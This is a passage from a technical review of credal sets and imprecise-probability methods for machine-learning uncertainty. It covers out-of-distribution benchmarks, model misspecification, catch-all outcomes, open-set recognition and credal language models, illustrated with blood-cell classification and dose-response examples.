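| Decalibration | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.698 | 0.258 | 0.095 |
| Local relative likelihood | 0.906 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.983 |

The wrapper's score of 0.025 means that it gave the breast scan lower uncertainty than the blood cell in more than 97% of pairs. The networks in the ensemble must have agreed, with high confidence, on which type of blood cell the scan showed. Training gave them no reason to disagree about such images, so their agreement is not evidence that they learned anything about breast scans. Reversing the ranking would make the results worse on colon tissue, where the same ensemble scores well above 0.5, so a user would have to know which kind of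 unfamiliar image to expect.

A corrupted image of a type A cell still has a correct label on the list, unlike a breast scan. Löhr and colleagues tested the methods on blood-cell images with 11 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Only the local method's sets grew substantially as accuracy fell. The results on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption were similar.

Plotting set width against accuracy is more informative here than checking whether damaged images rank above clean ones. If a network can still classify cells correctly under a new stain, its sets need not widen. An AUROC test would still count the narrow sets as failures, because a method scores higher on it for detecting any change of source, including a harmless one.

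### When the two tests conflict

Settings that improve the score on unfamiliar images can reduce coverage on familiar ones. The experiments in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* show this clearly because Löhr and colleagues ran both tests on the same CIFAR-10 ensembles.

| α | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Average interval width | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
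| 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.11 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| 0.6 | 0.634 | 0.14 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.18 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.23 | 0.582 | 0.700 |

Lowering α from 1.0 to 0.2 raises coverage from 50% to 75%, but cuts the score on house numbers from 0.948 to 0.582, not far above guessing. A low threshold admits networks that fit the training data badly. These networks disagree even about familiar images, so the credal sets for those images widen and become harder to tell apart from the sets for unfamiliar images.

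A predictor with low coverage can also have a high AUROC. Credal deep ensembles covered only 9% of the CIFAR-10 images, yet their AUROC was 0.943 on house numbers and 0.912 on CIFAR-100. The convex hull of an ordinary ensemble covered none and scored 0.955 and 0.914. This can happen because the AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Shrinking every interval to a thousandth of its width would leave the order by width unchanged, but almost no set would still contain the truth.

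A good score on unfamiliar images is not evidence that the lower and upper probabilities are right. This matters for anyone using a worst-case decision rule, which depends on the values of those bounds. In the October 2026 comparison, Löhr and colleagues set α to 0.95 for the relative-likelihood ensemble because high values detect unfamiliar images best. In the earlier experiments, that setting covered only 54% of familiar images. A laboratory that needs both good detection and accurate bounds could use one ensemble to decide which cells to refer and another, with a lower α, to supply the bounds. This would take roughly twice the computation.

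### Whether the benchmark measures ignorance at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the benchmarks themselves in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the listed labels is correct, not whether the input comes from a different source. The classifier may be uncertain about a familiar image that is hard to label, and confident about an unfamiliar one that has the features it associates with one of its classes. For example, a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either.

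In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Some ImageNet images contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other familiar ones, and scores based on their certainty distinguished these images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as certain about pictures of striped textures, which are not among the classes, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

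The images with several objects are less of a problem for credal sets than for the single predictions in this experiment. For an image of a cat and a dog, a good credal predictor can return a tiny set around equal probabilities, so its epistemic uncertainty stays low. The striped textures are a problem for both methods, as tests of the blood-cell ensembles on breast scans showed.

Li and colleagues give a separate argument against using epistemic uncertainty. As a learner sees more familiar data, its uncertainty about the model's parameters shrinks, and with unlimited data it has no epistemic uncertainty left, even about unfamiliar inputs. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from an existing network. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was about as bad as a model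 with no epistemic uncertainty.

The argument applies to any credal set that consists of the predictions of plausible models, because more data leaves fewer models plausible. It is less clear how far it applies to whole neural networks. A single layer on fixed features has few parameters, and enough data will determine all of them. A large network can fit every familiar image in many ways that give different predictions on unfamiliar ones, so some disagreement might remain even with unlimited data. But the breast scan results are a reason not to rely on this, because those networks' predictions could have differed and did not.

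### Comparing the input with the training data

Löhr and colleagues acknowledge the objection in their October 2026 paper and do not claim to resolve it. They reply that the local method, unlike an ensemble, compares each input's embedding directly with those of the training data. More training data near the familiar cells narrows the sets there but adds almost no evidence about a cell far from all of them, so the argument about unlimited data does not apply in the same way.

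This answers part of the objection. A set that is wide because the learner has little evidence nearby does represent ignorance about the label, but it does not show where the input came from. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so the learner has equally little evidence near each. But 2 is about seven times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones. A local credal set would rightly be wide at both points, but a benchmark would count the wide set at −2 as a mistake.

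The local method's dependence on the embedding is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues criticise methods based on such distances as well as those based on uncertainty. They trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their embeddings, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. It still made errors because the embeddings lacked some of the information needed to tell the images apart. Even with embeddings from the largest network they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect score.

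The distances also give weight to features that do not help. Li and colleagues improved a standard distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. The local method rescales its embeddings using only the training data, which cannot show in advance which differences will matter.

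In one of their smaller experiments, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dog embeddings overlapped heavily with the cat embeddings, and the distance-based detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. For a dog that falls among the cats, the local method would return a narrow credal set around "cat", just as it would return one around "B" for a type D cell that falls among the B cells.

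## When the truth lies outside every model considered

If the hypothesis space does not contain the true model, a credal set can shrink around a wrong answer, producing confident errors even on new data from the same source as the training data.

### Straight lines through a curve

Suppose a laboratory measures the response to doses spread evenly from 0 to 6. The true average response to a dose x is x², and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Nobody suspects a curve, so the staff fit straight lines. As the data grow, the best-fitting line approaches 6x − 6. It predicts 12 at a dose of 3, where the true average is 9, and 30 at a dose of 6, where the true average is 36.

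The laboratory can build a credal set by keeping every line with a relative likelihood of at least 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. With n measurements, moving the best-fitting line up or down by d multiplies its likelihood by e^(−nd²/50), so the largest shift this threshold allows is about 9.7/√n. The table shows the resulting range of average responses at a dose of 3, for data whose best-fitting line is close to 6x − 6.

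| Measurements | Range at dose 3 | Expected squared error from limited data | Squared error of the line 6x − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 to 15.1 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 11.0 to 13.0 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 to 12.3 | 0.025 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 11.9 to 12.1 | 0.0025 | 9 |

The range includes the true value of 9 with 10 measurements but not with 100, and further data only make the laboratory more confident in 12. The measurements fall mostly below the line at middling doses and above it at both ends, which is a sign that a straight line is the wrong model. Relative likelihood does not reflect this because it compares lines only with other lines.

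*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* describes the set of near-best models as a confidence region for the ground-truth model, under regularity conditions. When the ground-truth model is outside the hypothesis space, the region cannot contain it. Bayesian methods have the same problem. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that the posterior concentrates on the model closest to the truth, however far away that is. They cite a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart, which implies that Bayesian intervals can then contain the right value too often or too rarely.

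The last two columns of the table show the two parts of epistemic uncertainty that Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish. Here, approximation uncertainty is about which line is best, and model uncertainty is about whether any line is right. More measurements remove the approximation uncertainty but leave the model uncertainty at 9. A colleague who suggests trying a curve could remove the model uncertainty at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this kind of uncertainty "very difficult to capture, let alone quantify".

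Misspecification can also be mistaken for randomness. Suppose the laboratory estimates the random error at each dose from how far the measurements fall from the line. At a dose of 6, where the line is off by 6, it will find a variance of 61, which is the true variance of 25 plus 36, the square of the line's error. The aleatoric estimate is more than twice the right value, while the epistemic estimate approaches zero.

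### What a flexible network actually learns

Neural networks can fit almost any curve, which is the usual reason for ignoring model uncertainty. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) examines this reasoning. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network represents the true relation, but training may not find that network, and it may need an impractically large number of units.

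Training also narrows the range of models a network is likely to learn. Designers penalise large weights or stop training early to keep the network from memorising noise, and the standard training algorithm is itself biased towards some solutions. According to Lahlou and colleagues, a network may therefore not use all of its capacity, especially when data are scarce.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show how uncertainty estimates can fail when the truth lies outside every model considered. They generated data from a curve that oscillates more than seven times between inputs 0 and 0.4, with almost no noise, and then becomes smooth but noisy. An ensemble of ten networks, each predicting an average and a variance, missed the oscillations. In that region, it estimated substantial noise although the true noise was near zero, and little epistemic uncertainty although its predictions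 were wrong. The networks had the same regularisation and made similar errors, so they did not disagree. Other methods and a real data set gave similar results.

Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on 20 separate data sets, with ten random starts for each, to see how much predictions should vary. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was lower than this variation, because its members were all trained on the same data. The variation also leaves out any error that all 200 networks share. The researchers think epistemic uncertainty cannot be fully represented without access to the truth. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

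Their experiments used second-order distributions, not credal sets. But the credal wrapper builds its set from the smallest and largest of the same kind of predictions, so any error common to all the networks carries over into the set.

A network can also be flexible in one respect and rigid in another. Kato and colleagues describe a car approaching a fork, where the right steering angle is either left or right. A network that predicts a bell curve for the angle will centre it between the two, and the car will drive between the lanes. More units would let the centre follow the road more closely but would not give the curve a second peak. The networks in an ensemble of this kind would all predict the middle angle. Classifiers avoid this problem because they can output any distribution over a fixed list of labels.

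### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues measure the missing part from errors instead of disagreement. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the predictor's expected loss at an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. With squared loss, the line 6x − 6 has an expected loss of 25 + 9 = 34 at a dose of 3. The best possible predictor has an expected loss of 25, so the excess risk is 9.

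Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) trains a second model to predict the loss of the first, using examples that the first has not yet learned from. It then subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss. In one illustration, the DEUP paper fitted a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve with an error band, to points from two separate stretches of a line. Between the stretches, the band was far too narrow to contain the true curve. After five more points were added, the band almost vanished everywhere. The second model, trained on the first curve's errors, gave much more reasonable estimates.

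DEUP can detect misspecification without anyone knowing the right model, which no method based on disagreement can do. To subtract the randomness correctly, the laboratory needs an independent estimate of it, for instance from repeated measurements at the same dose. If it estimates the randomness from the line's own errors, it will subtract 34 instead of 25 and conclude that nothing is missing. When no independent estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues treat the predicted loss as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

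The error predictor also needs relevant errors to learn from. Held-out measurements at doses from 0 to 6 will show the curve, but they reveal little about a dose of 10, where the line predicts 54 and the true value is 100. Lahlou and colleagues designed the method largely for learners that keep collecting data, and they give the error predictor extra features, such as how dense the training data are around an input, to help it in new regions. A laboratory that has just changed its stain has no labelled errors under the new stain from which the predictor could learn.

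Researchers also disagree about what excess risk measures. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that there is no "ground truth" epistemic uncertainty, because a learner's uncertainty depends on its assumptions and prior knowledge. Excess risk describes how wrong a predictor is, which is often what its user wants to know, but a predictor can be right by luck. In the dose example, the line crosses the curve at doses of about 1.3 and 4.7, so the excess risk there is zero, although the laboratory understands those doses no better than any others.

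### Neighbourhoods around a model

The most direct remedy that uses sets is to enlarge the hypothesis space, for instance by including several network architectures. This works if one of the included architectures can produce the truth. Adding quadratic curves would solve the laboratory's problem, but adding flexibility blindly can increase the total error. Each coefficient that the laboratory estimates adds 25/n to the average squared error, where n is the number of measurements. A line has two coefficients, and its wrong shape adds another 7.2 on average. A polynomial with ten coefficients has no error from its shape, but with 20 measurements its total error is 12.5, compared with 9.7 for the line. With 100 measurements, the polynomial has the lower error, 2.5 compared with 7.7. Kato and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms and consider it an open question whether anyone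 can estimate both parts of the error in practice.

Another remedy keeps the model and adds a neighbourhood of distributions around it. The ε-contamination model from robust statistics contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) × fitted distribution + ε × any distribution.

If a classifier predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ε is 0.1, the probability of the first class ranges from 0.54 to 0.64. The set contains the truth if the fitted model is right at least 90% of the time, whatever happens the rest of the time. This suits data with occasional gross errors, such as mislabelled cells.

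Contamination handles a systematic error badly. At a dose of 6, the line gives a response below 20 a probability of 2.3%, while the true probability is 0.07%. A contaminated version of the line's distribution can give a probability that low only if ε is at least 0.97, and the required ε approaches 1 for more extreme responses. A ball of distributions does better. If distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, the ball needs a radius of 0.24 at a dose of 3 and 0.45 at a dose of 6 to include the true distribution. But the fitted lines don't show how large the radius should be, so somebody has to set it using other information.

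Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, raise a related objection to robust reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act under the worst case in a set. Most of that work assumes the set is a ball and the training data come from its centre, typically a simulator. The guarantee then holds only if the simulator is accurate enough and lies in the hypothesis space.

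### Learning the set from several sources

Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, infer the neighbourhood from data. Their learner has several training sets, perhaps from different hospitals, each with its own distribution over inputs and labels. It builds a credal set from them, and the theory then bounds the error of a model trained on data from a further hospital whose distribution lies in that set. Classical theory already gives such a bound for any distribution. With M hypotheses and n examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

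error of the learned model − error of the best hypothesis ≤ √(2 × (log M + log(2/δ)) / n).

For 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.15. Knowing the credal set allows a tighter bound. If the model is later used on another distribution in the set, the bound grows by the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two distributions in it. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) builds on this result and gives the exact diameter when only the labelling varies between sources.

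These bounds compare the learned model with the best hypothesis in the space, so they limit approximation uncertainty but not model uncertainty. A program restricted to straight boundaries can satisfy them and still classify badly. A sharper bound holds when some hypothesis makes no errors, but it is hard to extend to credal sets. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) assumes that some hypothesis makes no errors under at least one distribution in the credal set. The classical proof relies on there being no errors, but the training data may come from another distribution in the set, under which the same hypothesis does make them. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) concludes that the extension is not trivial and that several alternative conditions deserve study.

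The new distribution must also belong to the credal set, a requirement that Caprio and colleagues list as a limitation. They call the assumption natural when the training sets come from similar tasks, but one of their own recipes can exclude even the frequencies of a training set. In their example the possible outcomes are the numbers 1 to 10. One training set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other of six 5s and two 6s. The recipe takes the smallest positive frequency of each number as its lower probability, so 4 gets 1/3 although the second training set contains no 4s. The resulting credal set excludes the frequencies of that training set and rules out the seven numbers that appear in neither. A larger set would be safer, but the vacuous set, which contains every distribution, has a diameter of 1, and adding 1 to the error bound makes it useless.

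### Hypotheses about part of the world

The goal of all these remedies is still to find a distribution that describes the data completely. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) lets each hypothesis be a credal set, which can constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open.

The dose example shows the difference. No straight line matches the curve, but the statement "the average response is between 3 below and 6 above the line 6x − 6" is true at every dose from 0 to 6. At a dose of 3, this hypothesis allows averages from 9 to 18. The range stays that wide after 10,000 measurements because its width is part of the hypothesis and does not reflect a shortage of data.

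Kosoy works with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, observes an outcome and collects a reward. Kosoy's hypotheses assign each arm a credal set instead of the single distribution over outcomes that an ordinary hypothesis assigns. In every round, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set, possibly in response to the learner's earlier actions.

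In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not how the trips divide between the two destinations. In another, a doctor can predict one symptom from the treatment and a second from the treatment and the other symptoms, while a third follows no known pattern.

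The learner's performance has to be judged against something it could hope to achieve. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. Regret after T rounds is

T × V − expected total reward.

For a class of linear hypotheses, Kosoy's algorithm keeps regret over T rounds to roughly √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret per round then falls roughly as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to about a tenth. The benchmark is modest because the learner need not match the action that would have been best in hindsight. But several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees.

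Appel and Kosoy extend the approach to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can describe the people around it only with a credal set. Their regret bound grows with √T, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier one, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented an efficient learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, with regret of about √T, for the special case where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so these have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

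The class must still contain a true hypothesis, even if only a partial one. Appel and Kosoy consider this much more realistic than the usual assumption, since a family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large for any agent to handle. Kosoy and Pathak add that an agent cannot count on having the full truth in its hypothesis space when its surroundings include other agents as capable as itself. Partial hypotheses can also fail. If a new shopping centre changes how often residents go out, every hypothesis with a fixed total is false and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer could add a hypothesis that permits everything, which is certain to be true, but it would guarantee a reward of only 0 if rewards can be that low.

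### The case for "epistemic AI"

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Cuzzolin and colleagues make the broadest claim for set-based methods. They argue that a learner should start from complete ignorance and use evidence to reduce that ignorance, so that it stays prepared for unseen data. They share the objections to a fixed total of belief and to Bayesian averaging, and add that priors are arbitrary when data are scarce.

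Harold Jeffreys designed his prior, a standard non-informative choice, to stay the same when a problem is described with different parameters, so they are wrong to object that it changes. Their argument about fixed belief is stronger, and it does support using sets to represent ignorance among listed possibilities.

The empirical evidence comes mainly from image classification. Four set-based methods separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than four Bayesian and ensemble methods did, and they also had high accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. However, a method can rank unfamiliar images well and still have poor coverage, and the paper acknowledges that most set-based methods do not guarantee coverage.

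Misspecification plays little part in the argument. The paper identifies the main source of uncertainty in AI as insufficient data, in quantity and quality, and Manchingal's thesis defines epistemic uncertainty as the result of limited, biased or incomplete training data. The laboratory's 10,000 dose measurements are plentiful, unbiased and spread over the whole range, yet its straight lines are still wrong. Manchingal, Cuzzolin and colleagues also allow prior knowledge to "set a model space of solutions" before learning starts, and the laboratory went wrong at this step.

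The claim is right that sets can represent this kind of doubt. The range from 9 to 18 allows for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong model, and it contains the truth. But a credal predictor that bases its width on how much the fitted lines disagree cannot produce that range. After 10,000 measurements it will report 11.9 to 12.1, unless someone checks the line against the measurements and widens the set.

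## When the right answer is missing from the list of outcomes

Checking a model against its errors can justify a wider credal set, but widening the set cannot give probability to an outcome that is not on the list. If the laboratory's classifier has outputs only for types A, B and C, and the next cell is of type D, every distribution in the set gives the correct type zero probability.

### Why even the vacuous set rules out a fourth type

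The probabilities of A, B and C sum to 1 in every distribution in a credal set over these three types, so the upper probability of "none of these" is 0. This is true for a credal set of any size, including the vacuous set, which contains every distribution over the three types and so leaves the choice among them completely open.

Leaving an outcome off the list can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose that sending a patient home causes no loss if the cell is an A, B or C but a loss of 10,000 if it is anything else, and that a specialist's review always causes a loss of 5. Under every distribution in the vacuous set, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0, so Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all select it. A worst-case rule offers no protection here, because it covers only the distributions in the set, and all of them give zero probability to the cell being anything other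 than A, B or C.

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* explains epistemic uncertainty with an unknown deck of cards, which may contain duplicates, lack some cards or include jokers. A credal set over the 52 standard cards can represent doubt about duplicates and missing cards, but it gives a joker an upper probability of 0 unless jokers are also on the list of outcomes. The paper also says epistemic AI should be less "surprised" by unexpected data and better able to respond to unforeseen situations. A classifier with a fixed list of outcomes can achieve this for unfamiliar inputs, but it still can't account for an outcome that isn't on its list.

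### A wide set as an alarm

A defender of credal sets can reply that a set can be useful without including type D. If the D cell looks unlike the training cells, the local method of *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* returns nearly the whole triangle, and a program that refers cells with wide sets to a technician will refer this one. The method's high score on breast scans shows that this can work, since none of the blood-cell types is a correct label for a breast scan.

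A wide set indicates that the training data give little support for choosing among A, B and C. A D cell can cause this, but so can a blurred image or an A cell under a new stain. The laboratory would take a new image if the first was blurred, collect more labelled A cells if the stain was new, and change its list only for the D cell. Suppose 50 of 10,000 cells are Ds, and 40 of those 50 get wide sets, along with 1% of the other cells. The program then refers about 140 cells, 40 of which are Ds. The remaining ten Ds are treated as ordinary cells, perhaps because the network places them among the Bs.

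The alarm also depends on the designer's decision to refer wide sets, a rule that is not part of the set. The designer may well suspect that the list is incomplete, but the probabilities don't include that suspicion, so any program that computes expected losses from the set will still give type D no weight.

### Adding a catch-all

The obvious remedy is to add a fourth label, "none of these". The figures below come from applying two existing formulas to that label. They are a worked example, not the results of a tested method.

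If the laboratory has labelled 1,000 cells and has never used the label "none of these", the count-based interval for that label's probability, with s = 2, is [0, 2/1002], or about [0, 0.002]. The interval does not depend on a cell's features, so it is the same for every new cell, however strange.

The full naive credal classifier would take a cell's features into account. Suppose a new cell is large and grainy, and both properties are rare in every listed type. If 5% of the 400 A cells are large and 5% are grainy, A scores 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. Suppose B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.3, so the listed types total 1.9. If both imaginary cells are large, grainy cells of an unlisted type, the catch-all scores 2, and its upper probability is 2/(2 + 1.9), or about 0.51.

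The technicians had only three labels to choose from, so they would have called any D cells in the training data A, B or C. The absence of the label "none of these" among the 1,000 cells is therefore almost no evidence of how common unlisted types are, but both calculations treat it as evidence that they are rare.

The local method makes the catch-all depend on the evidence e near the new cell. Its upper probability follows from the formula for a class with no evidence:

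1 − α^(1/e).

With α = 0.95, the setting in the method's tests on unfamiliar images, the upper probability of the catch-all is as follows.

| Evidence near the cell | Count-based, without features | Local method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

The upper bound is tiny among familiar cells and close to 1 far from all of them, which looks right. But the lower bound is always 0, and any label without examples nearby gets the same interval as the catch-all. If all the evidence near a cell comes from As and e is 0.5, then B, C and the catch-all each get [0, 0.10]. The formula treats "none of these" as one more listed type with no examples. If the network places a D cell among the Bs, with e at 100, the catch-all's upper bound is 0.0005, which is as misleading as the original 0.

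### What a catch-all is worth

With a catch-all in the set, the danger of an unlisted type can affect a decision, but only after someone assigns the loss a number. Suppose again that sending the patient home is harmless for A, B and C, and call the loss for anything else L. The worst expected loss from sending the patient home is then L times the upper probability of the catch-all. If a review has a loss of 5, Γ-maximin selects the review when L exceeds about 9,700 at e = 100, 51 at e = 0.5, and 5 at e = 0.01.

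The training data contain no information about L. For a listed type, doctors know what follows from a wrong diagnosis. "None of these" could be a new disease, a speck of dust or a damaged slide, each with different consequences and a different best response. No one can work out those consequences or the best response from a catch-all, because it doesn't describe any particular case.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can evaluate such a possibility anyway. Their example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour it after weighing every side effect she can name, yet decide against it because she fears effects she cannot name. If her preferences are coherent, her refusal shows that she regards the catch-all as likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the benefits. She can base this judgement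 on experience, such as how harmful the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the view that the value of a catch-all reflects only how much a person likes surprises.

A laboratory could estimate L in the same way, from its record of missed diagnoses. Its staff would have to make this estimate, because credal predictors estimate probabilities, not losses. The estimate would also be an average over very different cases, so it may be good enough for deciding whether to call a specialist but would not help in choosing a treatment.

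### Rejecting unknown classes

Open-set recognition deals with inputs from classes absent from the training data. *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes the task as returning a distribution over the known classes, conditional on the input belonging to one of them, and a separate score for whether it does. A credal set over A, B and C could replace the distribution, under the same condition, and the score would then replace the catch-all. The score usually only ranks inputs, though, and turning it into a probability for use in expected losses would require examples of unknown classes.

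These scores are still unreliable. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested a network that identifies types of epileptic seizure from recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In each of four rounds, the network learned three types and was then tested on seizures that included types it had never seen. The network's highest class probability separated known from unknown seizures with an AUROC of 0.551, barely better than guessing. An energy score, which combines the raw scores of all classes, reached 0.642. At a threshold that preserved 95% of the network's accuracy on known types, the energy score still accepted 85% of the unknown seizures as known. Part of the problem was the network's accuracy on known types, which was only 55% to 74%.

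Results on ordinary photographs are better but far from safe. *TriScore* (2026) compares a new detector with existing ones on four image benchmarks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known classes, the new detector also accepted 50% of those from unknown classes on average, and a nearest-neighbour method accepted 49%. Difficulty varied greatly between benchmarks, with several standard scores reaching an AUROC of about 0.98 on handwritten digits but only 0.74 on a set of small photographs.

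Another approach is to train an explicit extra class. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), one type of model has a "garbage class" and rejects an input when this class gets the highest probability. Such a class needs training examples, and Li and colleagues show that it can miss unlisted things that don't resemble those examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

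Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to give all the listed classes equal probability on a collection of unrelated images. This teaches the network to signal unfamiliar images without adding a label. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images whose correct label was on the list. A laboratory that trained its classifier this way might catch more D cells but misclassify more A cells under a new stain.

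### Language models

A classifier rules out unlisted outcomes because its outputs are fixed. A language model writes its answer, so it can describe a cell type that nobody listed or reply that none of the suggested types fits. It builds the answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) treats choosing the next token as classification over a finite vocabulary and predicts weights for sets of tokens. Every distribution over the vocabulary still gives zero probability to anything outside it, but this restriction is harmless because the tokens can be combined into practically any answer.

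The restriction comes back when a program compares whole answers, because it can write out only a few of them. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) address this. They train five adapters, small sets of extra weights for one language model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters differ in their settings and in the random sample of data they are trained on. Their five predictions give each answer a lower and an upper probability.

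The program writes out the most promising answers and groups those with the same meaning. For each adapter, it computes the unexplored mass, which is the total probability of the answers it has not written out. Since those answers could mean anything, it adds the unexplored mass to the upper probability of every meaning. It commits to a meaning only if that meaning's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other meaning and is at least as large as the unexplored mass.

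Suppose one adapter gives "type A" a probability of 0.7 and "type B" 0.1, which leaves 0.2 unexplored. A second adapter gives them 0.6 and 0.1, which leaves 0.3 unexplored. The lower probability of "type A" is 0.6, which is higher than the upper probability of "type B" (0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4), so the program returns only "type A". If both adapters leave 0.6 unexplored, no answer can have a lower probability above 0.4. The program then returns all the answers it has found, along with an "unseen element".

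The unseen element works as a catch-all. Its probability depends on the question, and it needs no training examples of missing answers. Manchingal and colleagues tested the method with three language models on questions about a given passage. The program committed to a single answer for 31% to 48% of the questions, depending on the model. When they replaced the passage with a wrong one, the share fell to between 4% and 8%, mainly because the unexplored mass grew. When the program ignored the unexplored mass, it committed to an answer more often, but those answers were less accurate.

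Keeping the adapters' predictions separate did not always help. In one test with the Gemma model, the lower probability of the best answer detected replaced passages with an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.723 for the mutual information among the same adapters. Mutual information did better with the Qwen model.

A replaced passage is faulty evidence, which is different from an answer the model cannot produce. The unexplored mass covers only answers to which the adapters give some probability. If all five give the right answer almost none and favor the same common mistake, the unexplored mass may be close to zero and the program will commit to the mistake. The adapters share one underlying model, so they can easily share its gaps. The format of a question can also bring back a fixed list of answers. Although the program was not told that the answer to a multiple-choice question had to be one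 of four letters, almost every token it kept began one of the options.

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt language models to express imprecise probabilities in words. A user could ask such a model for the upper probability that none of the suggested answers is right, which a three-output classifier cannot provide. To find out whether the reply is informative, someone would have to test the model on questions where the right answer is not among the suggestions.

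The credal sets that Hofman and colleagues built for CLIP still cover only the descriptions the user has written. A user who suspects something is missing can add a description, but has to decide what to write.

### Who needs a catch-all

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner with a limited list of outcomes should always include a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson define a person's possibilities by the propositions she is aware of, so her probabilities for those possibilities sum to 1. Chloé de Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, objects that this has absurd consequences. Someone who can name only two film genres, comedy and thriller, would have to be certain that every film is one or the other. She should then be willing to bet her life on it, even though being unable to name a third genre is no reason to think that none exists.

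De Canson thinks the mistake is to confuse what a person can articulate with what she takes to be possible. People commonly have beliefs about catch-alls. Those who know little about cinema often suspect that a film belongs to a genre they have never heard of, and many scientists think that nobody has yet formulated the right theory in their field. On this view, a model of a person's beliefs needs a catch-all whenever she takes more to be possible than she can name, even if she is not thinking about the gap at the time.

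Steele and Stefánsson reject a catch-all that covers every other way the world could be, because defining it would require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which the reasoner lacks. They want to describe reasoning from the person's own point of view, so they accept only a "subjective catch-all", for people who suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete.

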